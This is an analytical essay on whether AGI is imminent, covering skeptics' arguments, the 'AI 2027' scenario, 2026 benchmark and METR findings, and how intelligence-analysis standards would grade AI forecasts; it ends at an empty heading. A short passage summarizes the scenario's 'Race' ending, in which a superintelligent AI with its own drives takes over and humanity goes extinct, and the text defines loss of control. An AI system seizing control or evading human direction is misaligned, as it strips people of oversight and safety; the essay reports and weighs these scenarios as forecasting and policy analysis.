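# Security analysts' skepticism about imminent AGI and AI extinction

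## What is disputed, and who disputes it

Many defense, intelligence and foreign policy analysts think current predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) are exaggerated. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Executives at leading AI companies have told governments that it is a few years away, some researchers warn that it or its successors could kill everyone, and a number of American politicians have begun to act on both messages. The skeptics point to technical limits, how slowly armies and economies adopt inventions, the lessons of nuclear history, and who gains from alarm. Others in the same field, some of them at the same institutes, think the predictions are likely enough to plan for.

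### What the words mean

There is no agreed threshold for AGI, and arguments about when it will arrive depend heavily on which one is chosen. Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, uses the term for technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Kannegieter came from machine-learning companies and wrote the piece for Lawfare, a site on law and national security. Jon Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, sets a much higher threshold, a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero", a forecast that could hold even if a company automated most office work.

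Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, argue in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025) that any policy of racing to AGI is dubious if nobody agrees on what would count as reaching it. This is a fair objection to a program with a defined endpoint, but a weaker one to a forecast that AI will have large effects. Britain industrialized, for example, even though nobody can name the year in which it became industrial.

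Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all domains. Some writers conflate it with AGI. Ben Zweibelson (2026) does so in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Marine Corps University Press, though he does explain how AGI could lead to superintelligence. If an AI can write a good doctoral dissertation in a month, its owner can run a thousand copies and use the findings from a thousand dissertations to improve the AI.

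That loop is the core of the intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that would follow if AI systems did the research that improves AI systems. Engineers already use AI to help write the software for its successors, as Lindsay notes developers at Anthropic do with Claude. If AI did all of this work, progress would no longer depend on how fast people think or how many people a company can hire, and each generation of AI could produce a better one sooner. Lindsay calls taking humans out of the process "a big if". Limits on chips, electricity and the time experiments take could also slow the loop, however capable the researchers are.

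Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human direction in ways people cannot readily stop or reverse. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* explains the idea by contrasting nuclear weapons, which need human operators, with a superintelligence, which would act on its own. Loss of control need not mean extinction. For example, a program that spread across the internet and that nobody could remove would qualify even if it killed no one.

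### Three claims that come apart

In Washington, these predictions tend to be made together. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after the release of ChatGPT, the ideas that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance became popular in policy circles. The arguments are easier to judge separately. The imminence claim is that AGI will arrive within a few years of when the claim is made. The decisiveness claim is that the first state to have AGI will gain a lasting, overwhelming advantage. The extinction claim is that advanced AI has a non-negligible chance of killing all humans. Some people accept one of these claims and reject another.

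Kannegieter rejects the claim that AGI is imminent but shares much of the worry behind the extinction claim. He thinks AGI by 2027 is very doubtful, though he considers none of the obstacles inherently unsolvable. He calls building aligned AI (AI that does what people want) "incredibly important", and he would prefer AGI to arrive later partly because that leaves more time for this work.

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who wrote a book on the AI company DeepMind, disputes the decisiveness claim. In a June 2026 interview, *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, he argues that a superb model on a laboratory's server brings no advantage by itself, because institutions will quarrel over how to adopt it, customers will ask who pays when it goes wrong, and somebody has to build and power the data centers. Yet Mallaby is very frightened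 of AI that already exists. He says that Anthropic's Mythos model could destabilize the whole internet, that Chinese developers are about eight months behind, and that if they continue as they have, they will release an equivalent that anyone can download, including criminals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Zweibelson quotes at length, make the strongest form of the extinction claim. They write that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. If they are right, the decisiveness claim is false, because the winner of the race would die too and gain no advantage.

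### The predictions that the skeptics answer

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same rank. Hundreds of AI researchers signed it. The statement was easy to sign and hard to refute because it gave no date, mechanism or probability. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, starts from it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), though he misdates it to 2024. Pandemics and nuclear war seem to him more real and tangible concerns than "AI doom".

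Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, added dates and a mechanism to the case for imminent AGI. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI smarter than people, until OpenAI fired him that April. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he was fired because he had asked outside experts for comments on a safety document and the company regarded this as a leak. Kannegieter notes near the top of his reply that Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay.

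In his 165-page essay, Aschenbrenner starts by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that the computing power behind the best models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly threefold, and that better algorithms contribute about as much again. Multiplied together, these give a tenfold gain in effective computing power every year. He says this kind of growth took OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-schooler (GPT-4) in four years. He also expects gains from what he calls "unhobbling", which means giving models tools, internet access and room to work through a problem in steps, so that they can use abilities they already have. He argues that four more years of all this should bring another jump of the same size, making AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

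From there, Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion, in which vast numbers of AGI copies do AI research, compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and reach superintelligence before 2030. He likens the leap to the one from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he concludes that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world is at stake in the race with China. He also asks there whether humanity will avoid destroying itself along the way.

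Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, warned that the essay relied on "lots of speculation and projection" but found it a useful synthesis of what senior people in Silicon Valley were saying to one another. The essay's conclusion depends on every step of its argument. Kannegieter disputes the early steps, starting with the comparison between a language model and a schoolchild, and Mallaby disputes the last step, from having the best model to having power.

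In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, argued that the United States needed an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Horowitz and Kahn cite this as one of several signs of official interest in AGI. In September 2024 Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing that AGI was "here and now" and that the latest predictions put it one to three years away. In June 2025 Representative Jill Tokuda called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats, and a month later Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill that would require the Pentagon to set up an AGI steering committee.

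In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, which tells the forecast as a story. A fictional American company hands more and more of its research to its own AI agents while China tries to keep up. In a passage Lindsay quotes, defense officials start to take seriously scenarios that had been "mere hypotheticals a year earlier," in which AI undermines nuclear deterrence or a six-month lead in cyberwarfare leaves an opponent blind and defenseless. The officials conclude that they must keep building or lose catastrophically to China.

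The story then splits into two endings. In "Slowdown", safety measures prevail and the resulting AI benefits everyone. In "Race", a superintelligent AI with drives of its own takes over, humanity goes extinct apart from a few creatures that the AI keeps much as people keep pets, and the machines spread into the galaxy. The officials in the story act on their belief in the decisiveness claim, which in "Race" contributes to the extinction and leaves no state holding the advantage. Lindsay writes that extrapolations like these look precise and scientific but rest on "dubious assumptions about relationships and models".

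### The security community and its habits

The people who respond to these predictions are civilian officials, military officers and intelligence analysts, along with the scholars at think tanks and universities who advise them. People often move between the two groups, as Horowitz did when he went from a university to the Pentagon and back. Colin Kahl, formerly the Pentagon's top policy official, writes on AI with Jim Mitre of RAND. These people have always had ties to those who worry about extinction. According to Transformer, Jason Matheny researched existential risk at Oxford and then worked at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He later became head of RAND, where Vermeer works.

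People trained in this field tend to ask who would use a powerful new technology, against whom and with what aim, and whether the organization that owns it could make it work. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) has a fair sample of the field among its authors, including Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and students of war and arms control such as James Fearon, who is best known for asking why states fight when a bargain would leave both sides better off. Lindsay's own worries are nearly all about people: leaders who miscalculate because they expect too much of AI, long wars that AI fails to win, and officers who grow dependent on it. He thinks judgment, by which he means goals, values and norms, remains as much a human function in war as it was in the Bronze Age.

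This way of thinking is good at catching forecasts that assume an invention leads directly to victory, but less good at assessing a danger that involves no adversary. Lindsay borrows the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn" and treats it as a reason to doubt that AGI is coming. But people could lose control of a system that cares about nothing, if it pursued its task competently and nobody could switch it off. Zweibelson makes a related complaint about military theorists, most of whom assume that new weapons change the character of war but not its nature. He expects AGI within a decade and thinks it will prove that assumption wrong.

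An analyst's employer is a poor guide to the analyst's view. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations predicted that 2026 would end the debate between hype and skepticism and make plain AI's "immense power and real-world impact". Weeks later, his colleagues Mallaby and Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist and the Council's first technologist in residence, published *The AI Trilemma* (2026). According to Mallaby, they called the belief in a winning dash to AGI the "singularity delusion" in that essay.

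The skeptics differ on policy as much as they do in their reasons for skepticism. Horowitz and Kahn want the US government to spend billions of dollars adopting today's AI, above all in the Pentagon. Mallaby wants a federal authority with the power to test frontier models and block dangerous ones. Lindsay suspects that big AI firms ask for safety regulation partly to keep out smaller rivals.

### Skeptics and hawks

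Competition hawks argue that safety rules or pauses would hand the lead in AI to China. Like the skeptics, they are impatient with talk of slowing down for fear of extinction, but many of them believe that AGI is near. According to Transformer, the strategy that took hold in Washington held that the two countries were locked in a race to AGI and that the United States had to do everything to stop China from getting there first. Much of the case for haste depends on the claims that AGI is near and that reaching it first would be decisive.

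The skeptics deny those claims, though some of them want an American victory as much as any hawk does. Horowitz and Kahn call the contest with China a marathon and fear that the United States will lose it by sprinting after something that might not exist. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five separate races, including the integration of AI into the economy and into national security organizations, and argue that reaching the frontier first does not decide the contest. Kannegieter fears what governments do when they believe that everything depends on the next three years. He recalls the red scares and the domino theory, and thinks leaders in that state of mind could "rationalize almost anything". Mallaby, who is furthest from the hawks, suggests that a somewhat stronger China might be stabilizing, and he would ease chip export controls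 a little in return for a joint agreement to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists.

*The Manhattan Trap* also opposes the race, but it accepts the hawks' premise that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and assumes that rival governments understand this. A government that expects to lose everything once its rival finishes has a strong motive to attack before then, so the same assumptions that make the race look worthwhile also make it extremely dangerous.

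## Whether human-level AI is close

Analysts who deny that AGI is near have relied mostly on a technical argument about what language models cannot do. They made it in 2024 and 2025, often with figures, so readers can now compare it with what happened. Its central claims, that models cannot reason or use tools well, turned out to be wrong. The skeptics' better evidence today concerns work that is hard to check and the gap between automating AI research and automating everything else.

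### Four objections from 2024

Kannegieter set out the technical argument in August 2024, in reply to Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027. It comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models cannot reason. They match patterns in their training data, so they fail at problems the data does not cover, and research is full of such problems.
2. Good training data will run short, and some of the data that matters most does not exist in written form.
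3. Nobody knows how to stop hallucinations, the false but plausible statements that models produce. An AI researcher that built on its own fabrications would be useless.
4. Better prompts and tools, such as internet access, will not rescue the models, because using tools well already takes general intelligence.
5. AGI by 2027 is therefore very doubtful.

For the first premise, Kannegieter collected experiments in which a model could not have just memorized the answer. On the ARC puzzles, abstract problems that involve no language, the best model had scored 43% by July 2024, while people averaged 84%. GPT-4 could add or multiply small numbers but never got above 10% accuracy once the numbers reached five digits. Models that had learned "A is B" did no better than chance at completing "B is". Kannegieter concluded that the models had never learned the rules of arithmetic or identity, only which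 words and symbols tend to go together.

Kannegieter also disputed some of the evidence on the other side. In 2023 researchers plotted data from a language model on a map, found that cities landed on or near their true continents, and claimed the model contained a literal picture of the world. He replied that Dallas appears in texts alongside Houston far more often than alongside Hamburg, so a system that tracked only which words occur together would produce much the same map.

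He cited analysts whose median estimate was that models would run out of high-quality public text to train on in 2028. Copyright suits might remove part of the supply before then, and the models' own output might degrade the rest as it spreads across the web. He added that much expertise has never been recorded. A master chef may be unable to explain what he does, and AI researchers also know things they have never written down.

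He argued that hallucinations made language models unreliable, and that nobody would ride in a self-driving car that was right only 90% of the time. General Motors' Cruise cars still needed human help every 2.5 to 5 miles. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called hallucinations "an inherent feature" of language models, but Aschenbrenner used the word only once in 165 pages.

### What happened to them

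The claim about reasoning began to fail within months. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC, according to The Week's *The god in the machine*. That was above the human average Kannegieter had given. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, had given that a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

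Harder tests followed. The research group Epoch AI runs a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath, whose most difficult problems make up Tier 4. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

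A skeptic could suspect that the answers to benchmark problems had leaked into the training data, but open problems have no known answers to leak. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. On October 6 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

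These successes were part of a broader pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. djbinder also checked whether AI is only good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

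Kannegieter's own test of reasoning was whether a system could handle problems whose answers lay outside its training data. By that test, the claim that "models cannot reason" is false. Models may still be doing an elaborate form of pattern matching, but a defense planner could not infer from that description what they will be unable to do.

The objection about tools has also turned out to be weak. A model that multiplies badly unaided can write a line of code and run it, which solves the problem of five-digit arithmetic. Kannegieter's deeper worry was that models would not know which tool to use or when. Coding agents, in which a model writes software, runs it and corrects it over many steps, have to make such choices constantly, and people pay a great deal for them. Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI employee and one of the people behind *AI 2027*, noted that Anthropic's Claude Code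 was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. AI systems are also doing the kind of work Kannegieter expected hallucinations to ruin. By August, they were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

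The prediction about data runs to 2028, but so far no shortage has stopped progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) revisited his March 2025 forecast that four things would keep working: training on more data, reinforcement learning (in which a model practices on tasks and gets rewarded for success), giving models more computing time per answer, and building agents around them. All four still worked in October 2026. Only the first depends heavily on the stock of human writing, which may be why Kannegieter's warning mattered less than he expected. The courts have not cut off the supply of data either. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, two California judges found in June 2025 that AI companies' training was fair use, though one added that such copying will often be illegal.

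Kannegieter was closer to right about hallucinations. Proof-checking software rejects false proofs, and a good set of tests rejects broken programs, so an AI system can make many failed attempts and still deliver a correct result. Such checks made unreliability matter much less in mathematics and programming, but they did not eliminate it, and much professional work has no comparable way to check results.

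### Where the models still fall short

Epoch AI tested models on that kind of work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on November 17, 2026. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the output by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

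This is the best recent evidence for the skeptics, partly because it comes from a group that measures AI progress professionally and has declared one of its own benchmarks saturated. It fits an argument of Kannegieter's that has held up better than his four premises. He objected to Aschenbrenner's ranking of models from preschooler to high-schooler because models and people are good at different things. He wrote that a typical teenager cannot write a grocery list in iambic pentameter but can probably be trusted not to suggest thickening pizza sauce with glue. In 2026 the contrast is between models' ability to settle a famous conjecture and their difficulty writing a research memo that an employer would accept.

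Epoch's result is good evidence that AGI had not arrived by November 2026, but it is little help in predicting how long the remaining progress will take. The gap also varied by task, and two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

Lindsay, Horowitz and Kahn all wrote in the autumn of 2025, after the Olympiad result but before the wave of proofs. Horowitz and Kahn listed technical limits of their own that September, but Lindsay's near-zero estimate, which runs to 2041, does not depend on benchmarks. He grants that machines will beat people at many particular tasks, as they already do at chess and Go. He thinks that stories about AGI misunderstand what intelligence, organization and politics are, though he admits that he cannot do those questions justice in a short essay. One of his illustrations is that a language model will explain why superintelligence is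 inevitable and then, when asked, explain just as fluently why the idea is nonsense. A competent barrister can do the same, so this is weak evidence that the machine lacks ability, whatever it implies about sincerity.

The proofs of 2026 make Lindsay's number hard to defend, though they do not strictly refute him, because he names no result that would change his mind. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which The Week cites, gave even odds of a system outperforming people at all tasks by 2047. Respondents with that median would normally put a good deal of probability before 2041. Even Ege Erdil, a researcher known for expecting a long wait, gave 2040 as his median for full automation in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in late November 2026. Erdil therefore sees an even chance of something at least as demanding as AGI by a year before Lindsay's last date.

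### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast dates several times since publishing *AI 2027*, and both camps have cited the revisions as proof that they were right.

The first change was toward later dates. Much of the project's early forecasting relied on a measure by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025, but models did not reach it. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with roughly 210 days historically, but there were no very large jumps.

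By January 2026, newspapers were reporting that Kokotajlo had pushed back his dates. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, took this as vindication. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term "and never was", and that the country had built its policy on speculation. Marcus's claim went further than Kokotajlo's revision, which put the median for an "automated coder" at late 2029, only months after that term ends. The project defines this milestone as the point at which the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

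Within three months the forecasts were moving earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published on April 2, brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo gave two main reasons. METR's newer data implied that the time horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than the five and a half the pair had previously assumed. He had also decided that an automated coder would need to handle tasks worth one year of human work, not three, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Others can check the measured doubling time, but the cut from three years to one is a personal judgment that a skeptic can reasonably discount.

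The forecasters themselves, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), conceded in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. The forecasters now preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers, measure how quickly the gain over normal speed doubles, and project that forward. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

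On November 5, METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), METR spent 11 weeks there, interviewing staff and examining internal data. It tracked a combined score from many tests, most of which had clear goals and checkable results. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year. From October 2025 they gained about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the questions, this ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

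METR then estimated that, for October 2026, perhaps 80% of the extra speed came from AI doing the research. It called this figure a very uncertain guess. It also judged that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, could not explain the change, but it removed the detailed evidence for this from the public version.

If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10 that in August even the most aggressive of the project's modeled forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The update put AI's contribution five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

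All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Lifland and colleagues projected the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly, warned that the modeling might contain errors, and could not firmly explain why their earlier model had failed.

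A skeptic can fairly object that a forecast that moves by years because of one report, whose most important number is a guess, is not a sound basis for a crash program. But the model had underestimated AI, whereas the charge of hype would predict an overestimate. Todd found the same pattern when he scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but someone who had read their "six months" as six to eighteen would have done well. These were short-range forecasts, so a good record on them doesn't show that anyone's date for AGI is right. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted the executives' confidence with the average expert's caution, and Todd's results count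 against treating that caution as the safe assumption.

The defense press soon reported the change of mood. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) wrote in Defense One on November 19 that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year, because AI was speeding up research and might set off a runaway loop. Nextgov/FCW, which covers technology in the US government, reported under the same headline that month that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

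Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind largely because he saw AI advance in fields where results are easy to verify and considered what that implied for AI research.

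### From AI research to everything else

Patel's argument depends on a step that the METR report does not establish. Karthik Tadepalli, who had written an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, describes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) how he grew uneasy about what people were inferring from them. The report is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, which people who expect a long wait can accept. But they doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to AI that beats experts at everything, because progress in other fields may depend on data that somebody has to go out and collect. METR did not study that step, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds about it.

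Tadepalli's argument is a stronger form of Kannegieter's point about unrecorded expertise. Kannegieter used that point to argue that AI could not take over AI research, but that argument now looks weak. Tadepalli allows that AI could take over AI research and asks what would happen next in fields such as intelligence analysis or diplomacy, where feedback is slow and nobody can run a proof checker. Epoch's results are at least consistent with this argument. The usual reply, which nobody has yet been able to test, is that a large enough population of superhuman researchers would find ways to learn from much less data.

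Tadepalli also suspects that part of the speedup came from experimental compute, the chips a laboratory uses to try out ideas rather than to train the final model. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out. If Anthropic progressed faster largely because it had more chips for experiments, then AI's share was smaller than 80% and the feedback loop is weaker than the November forecasts assume.

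Even some people who take the loop very seriously thought the AI Futures Project had gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had tried to slow down. Erdil, whose timelines are long, still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The disagreement is between about one chance in five and roughly even odds, over a period of a few years.

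### Whether the missing definition matters

Lindsay complains that definitions of AGI are "all over the map", but forecasters can avoid much of this problem by naming a specific milestone. For example, people can answer, at least in principle, whether a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI without agreeing on what "general intelligence" means. Mowshowitz makes the related point that people who quote timelines may be predicting quite different events: a system in a laboratory, an effect in the physical world, or the moment after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

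Vagueness is harmful when it leads people to treat evidence about one milestone as evidence about another. The researchers in The Week's survey gave 2047 as the date for a system that outperforms people at all tasks. The surveyed researchers whom Kannegieter cites gave about 2060 for automating work such as AI research, and some time in the 2100s for full automation of labor. A skeptic and an enthusiast can therefore both quote AI researchers accurately and give dates more than half a century apart.

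The November forecasts can cause the same confusion. An official who hears that "AGI is likely in 2027" may have heard about the superhuman AI researcher, which the forecasters do call likely that year. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is closer to the definition of AGI used here, and their estimates for that range from about one chance in three to about two in three. If Tadepalli is right, the superhuman AI researcher could arrive on schedule and an army could still wait many years for an AI that can do the work of its staff officers.

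## How intelligence analysts would grade these forecasts

"Likely" is a vague word too. *Analytic Standards* (2015), or ICD 203, is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies. It sets which words analysts may use for which probabilities and what else a judgment has to state. The directive doesn't bind forecasters who write blogs or professors who reply to them, but it is a useful test because intelligence officials work under it and it was not written to take sides about AI.

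### From "serious possibility" to a table of terms

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked the other board members, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although all had agreed to the wording.

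Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a chart. Their first version attached odds to eleven phrases, but they dropped it because the evidence was too rough for such fine distinctions and readers would have missed them anyway. The second had five bands, from "almost certain" (about 93%) down to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). One colleague objected that this gave language a bogus precision. Kent called those who resisted "poets", and their resistance led him to give up on an agreed vocabulary for the time being.

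Official rules came much later. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, the flawed analysis that preceded the Iraq War, used confidence language without explaining it. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led Congress in 2004 to require evaluations of how well the agencies express uncertainty. The first ICD 203 followed in 2007. The 2015 version offers two sets of terms and strongly discourages analysts from mixing them:

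| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Analysts must also distinguish an event's likelihood from their confidence in that estimate, which depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it. For example, someone can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence that a foreign leader has a 50% chance of resigning. Analysts may not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily take "high confidence" to mean "very likely".

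Most of the other rules cover what must accompany the number. Analysts describe their sources, including how old the information is, what access the source had, and what motives or biases might affect it. They state any assumption the argument depends on and explain how the judgment would change if that assumption were wrong. They assess alternatives, especially when forecasting trends or when an improbable event would have very large effects. Where they can, they name indicators, meaning developments that would change the judgment if detected. Under ODNI's rules, analysts also "should not avoid difficult judgments" to reduce the risk of being wrong.

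### Grading the November forecast

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In the directive's terms, that range runs from "unlikely" through "roughly even chance" to "likely", so an official could cite the forecast in support of any of the three.

The range Lifland and colleagues give could mean that each of the six people who signed the update is unsure across all of it, or that one says 35% and another 65%. If they disagree, readers need to know who thinks what and why, which nobody knew about "serious possibility". If they share the uncertainty, "roughly even chance" is the natural term, and the reasons for the width of the range belong in the statement about confidence. Kent warned that calling a 30% chance "improbable" sounds much more negative than the writer intends when the matter is important.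 Many readers would likewise take "unlikely" as reassurance, though it is the correct term for a 35% chance of AI that surpasses every kind of expert.

The outcome also needs a more precise definition. The update describes it both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. Most white-collar workers are not top experts, so the first could arrive well before the second.

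The update handles sources fairly well. It names METR's investigation of Anthropic as the biggest single influence and includes METR's range of uncertainty, in which Anthropic could be progressing anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as it used to. An agency would also want the update to explain that METR depended on Anthropic for access. The update's other methods are less independent than they look. One extends Anthropic's published graph of how much of its research AI has automated. Another uses workers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which the forecasters concede may be too optimistic. These methods all give dates in 2027 or 2028 partly because they rely on evidence about the same company.

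Analysts would also judge the forecasters as sources, using their track record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. Progress in 2025 was therefore slower than they had expected, but by November 2026 it was faster than their model had predicted. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that people with a good record on AI earned it on technical questions and have done worse on politics. This matters because the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and whether anyone slows down is a political question.

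The estimate depends most on an assumption Tadepalli disputes, that such a researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts in every field. An analyst would have to state this assumption next to the estimate and explain how far the estimate would fall without it.

The update does best at explaining a change of view. The forecasters report that Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and they name the evidence that moved them. The update then calls for pausing frontier development or slowing it substantially. An agency editor would cut this, because intelligence analysts may not let a preference for a policy influence their judgments. The call doesn't prove bias, since people who expect catastrophe will naturally want a pause.

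A version that followed the rules might read:

> There is a roughly even chance that, before 2028, some company will have AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This judgment assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, and that AI able to replace the best AI researchers will soon master other fields. If progress in those fields has to wait for new data, this is unlikely to happen by then. Confidence is low because the main evidence is one investigation of a speedup at one company, and it includes a figure that the investigators call a guess. A similar speedup at a second company would raise confidence. Evidence that extra computing power for experiments caused the speedup would lower the estimate.

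This is duller than the original, but an official could not easily misquote it.

### Below the bottom of the table

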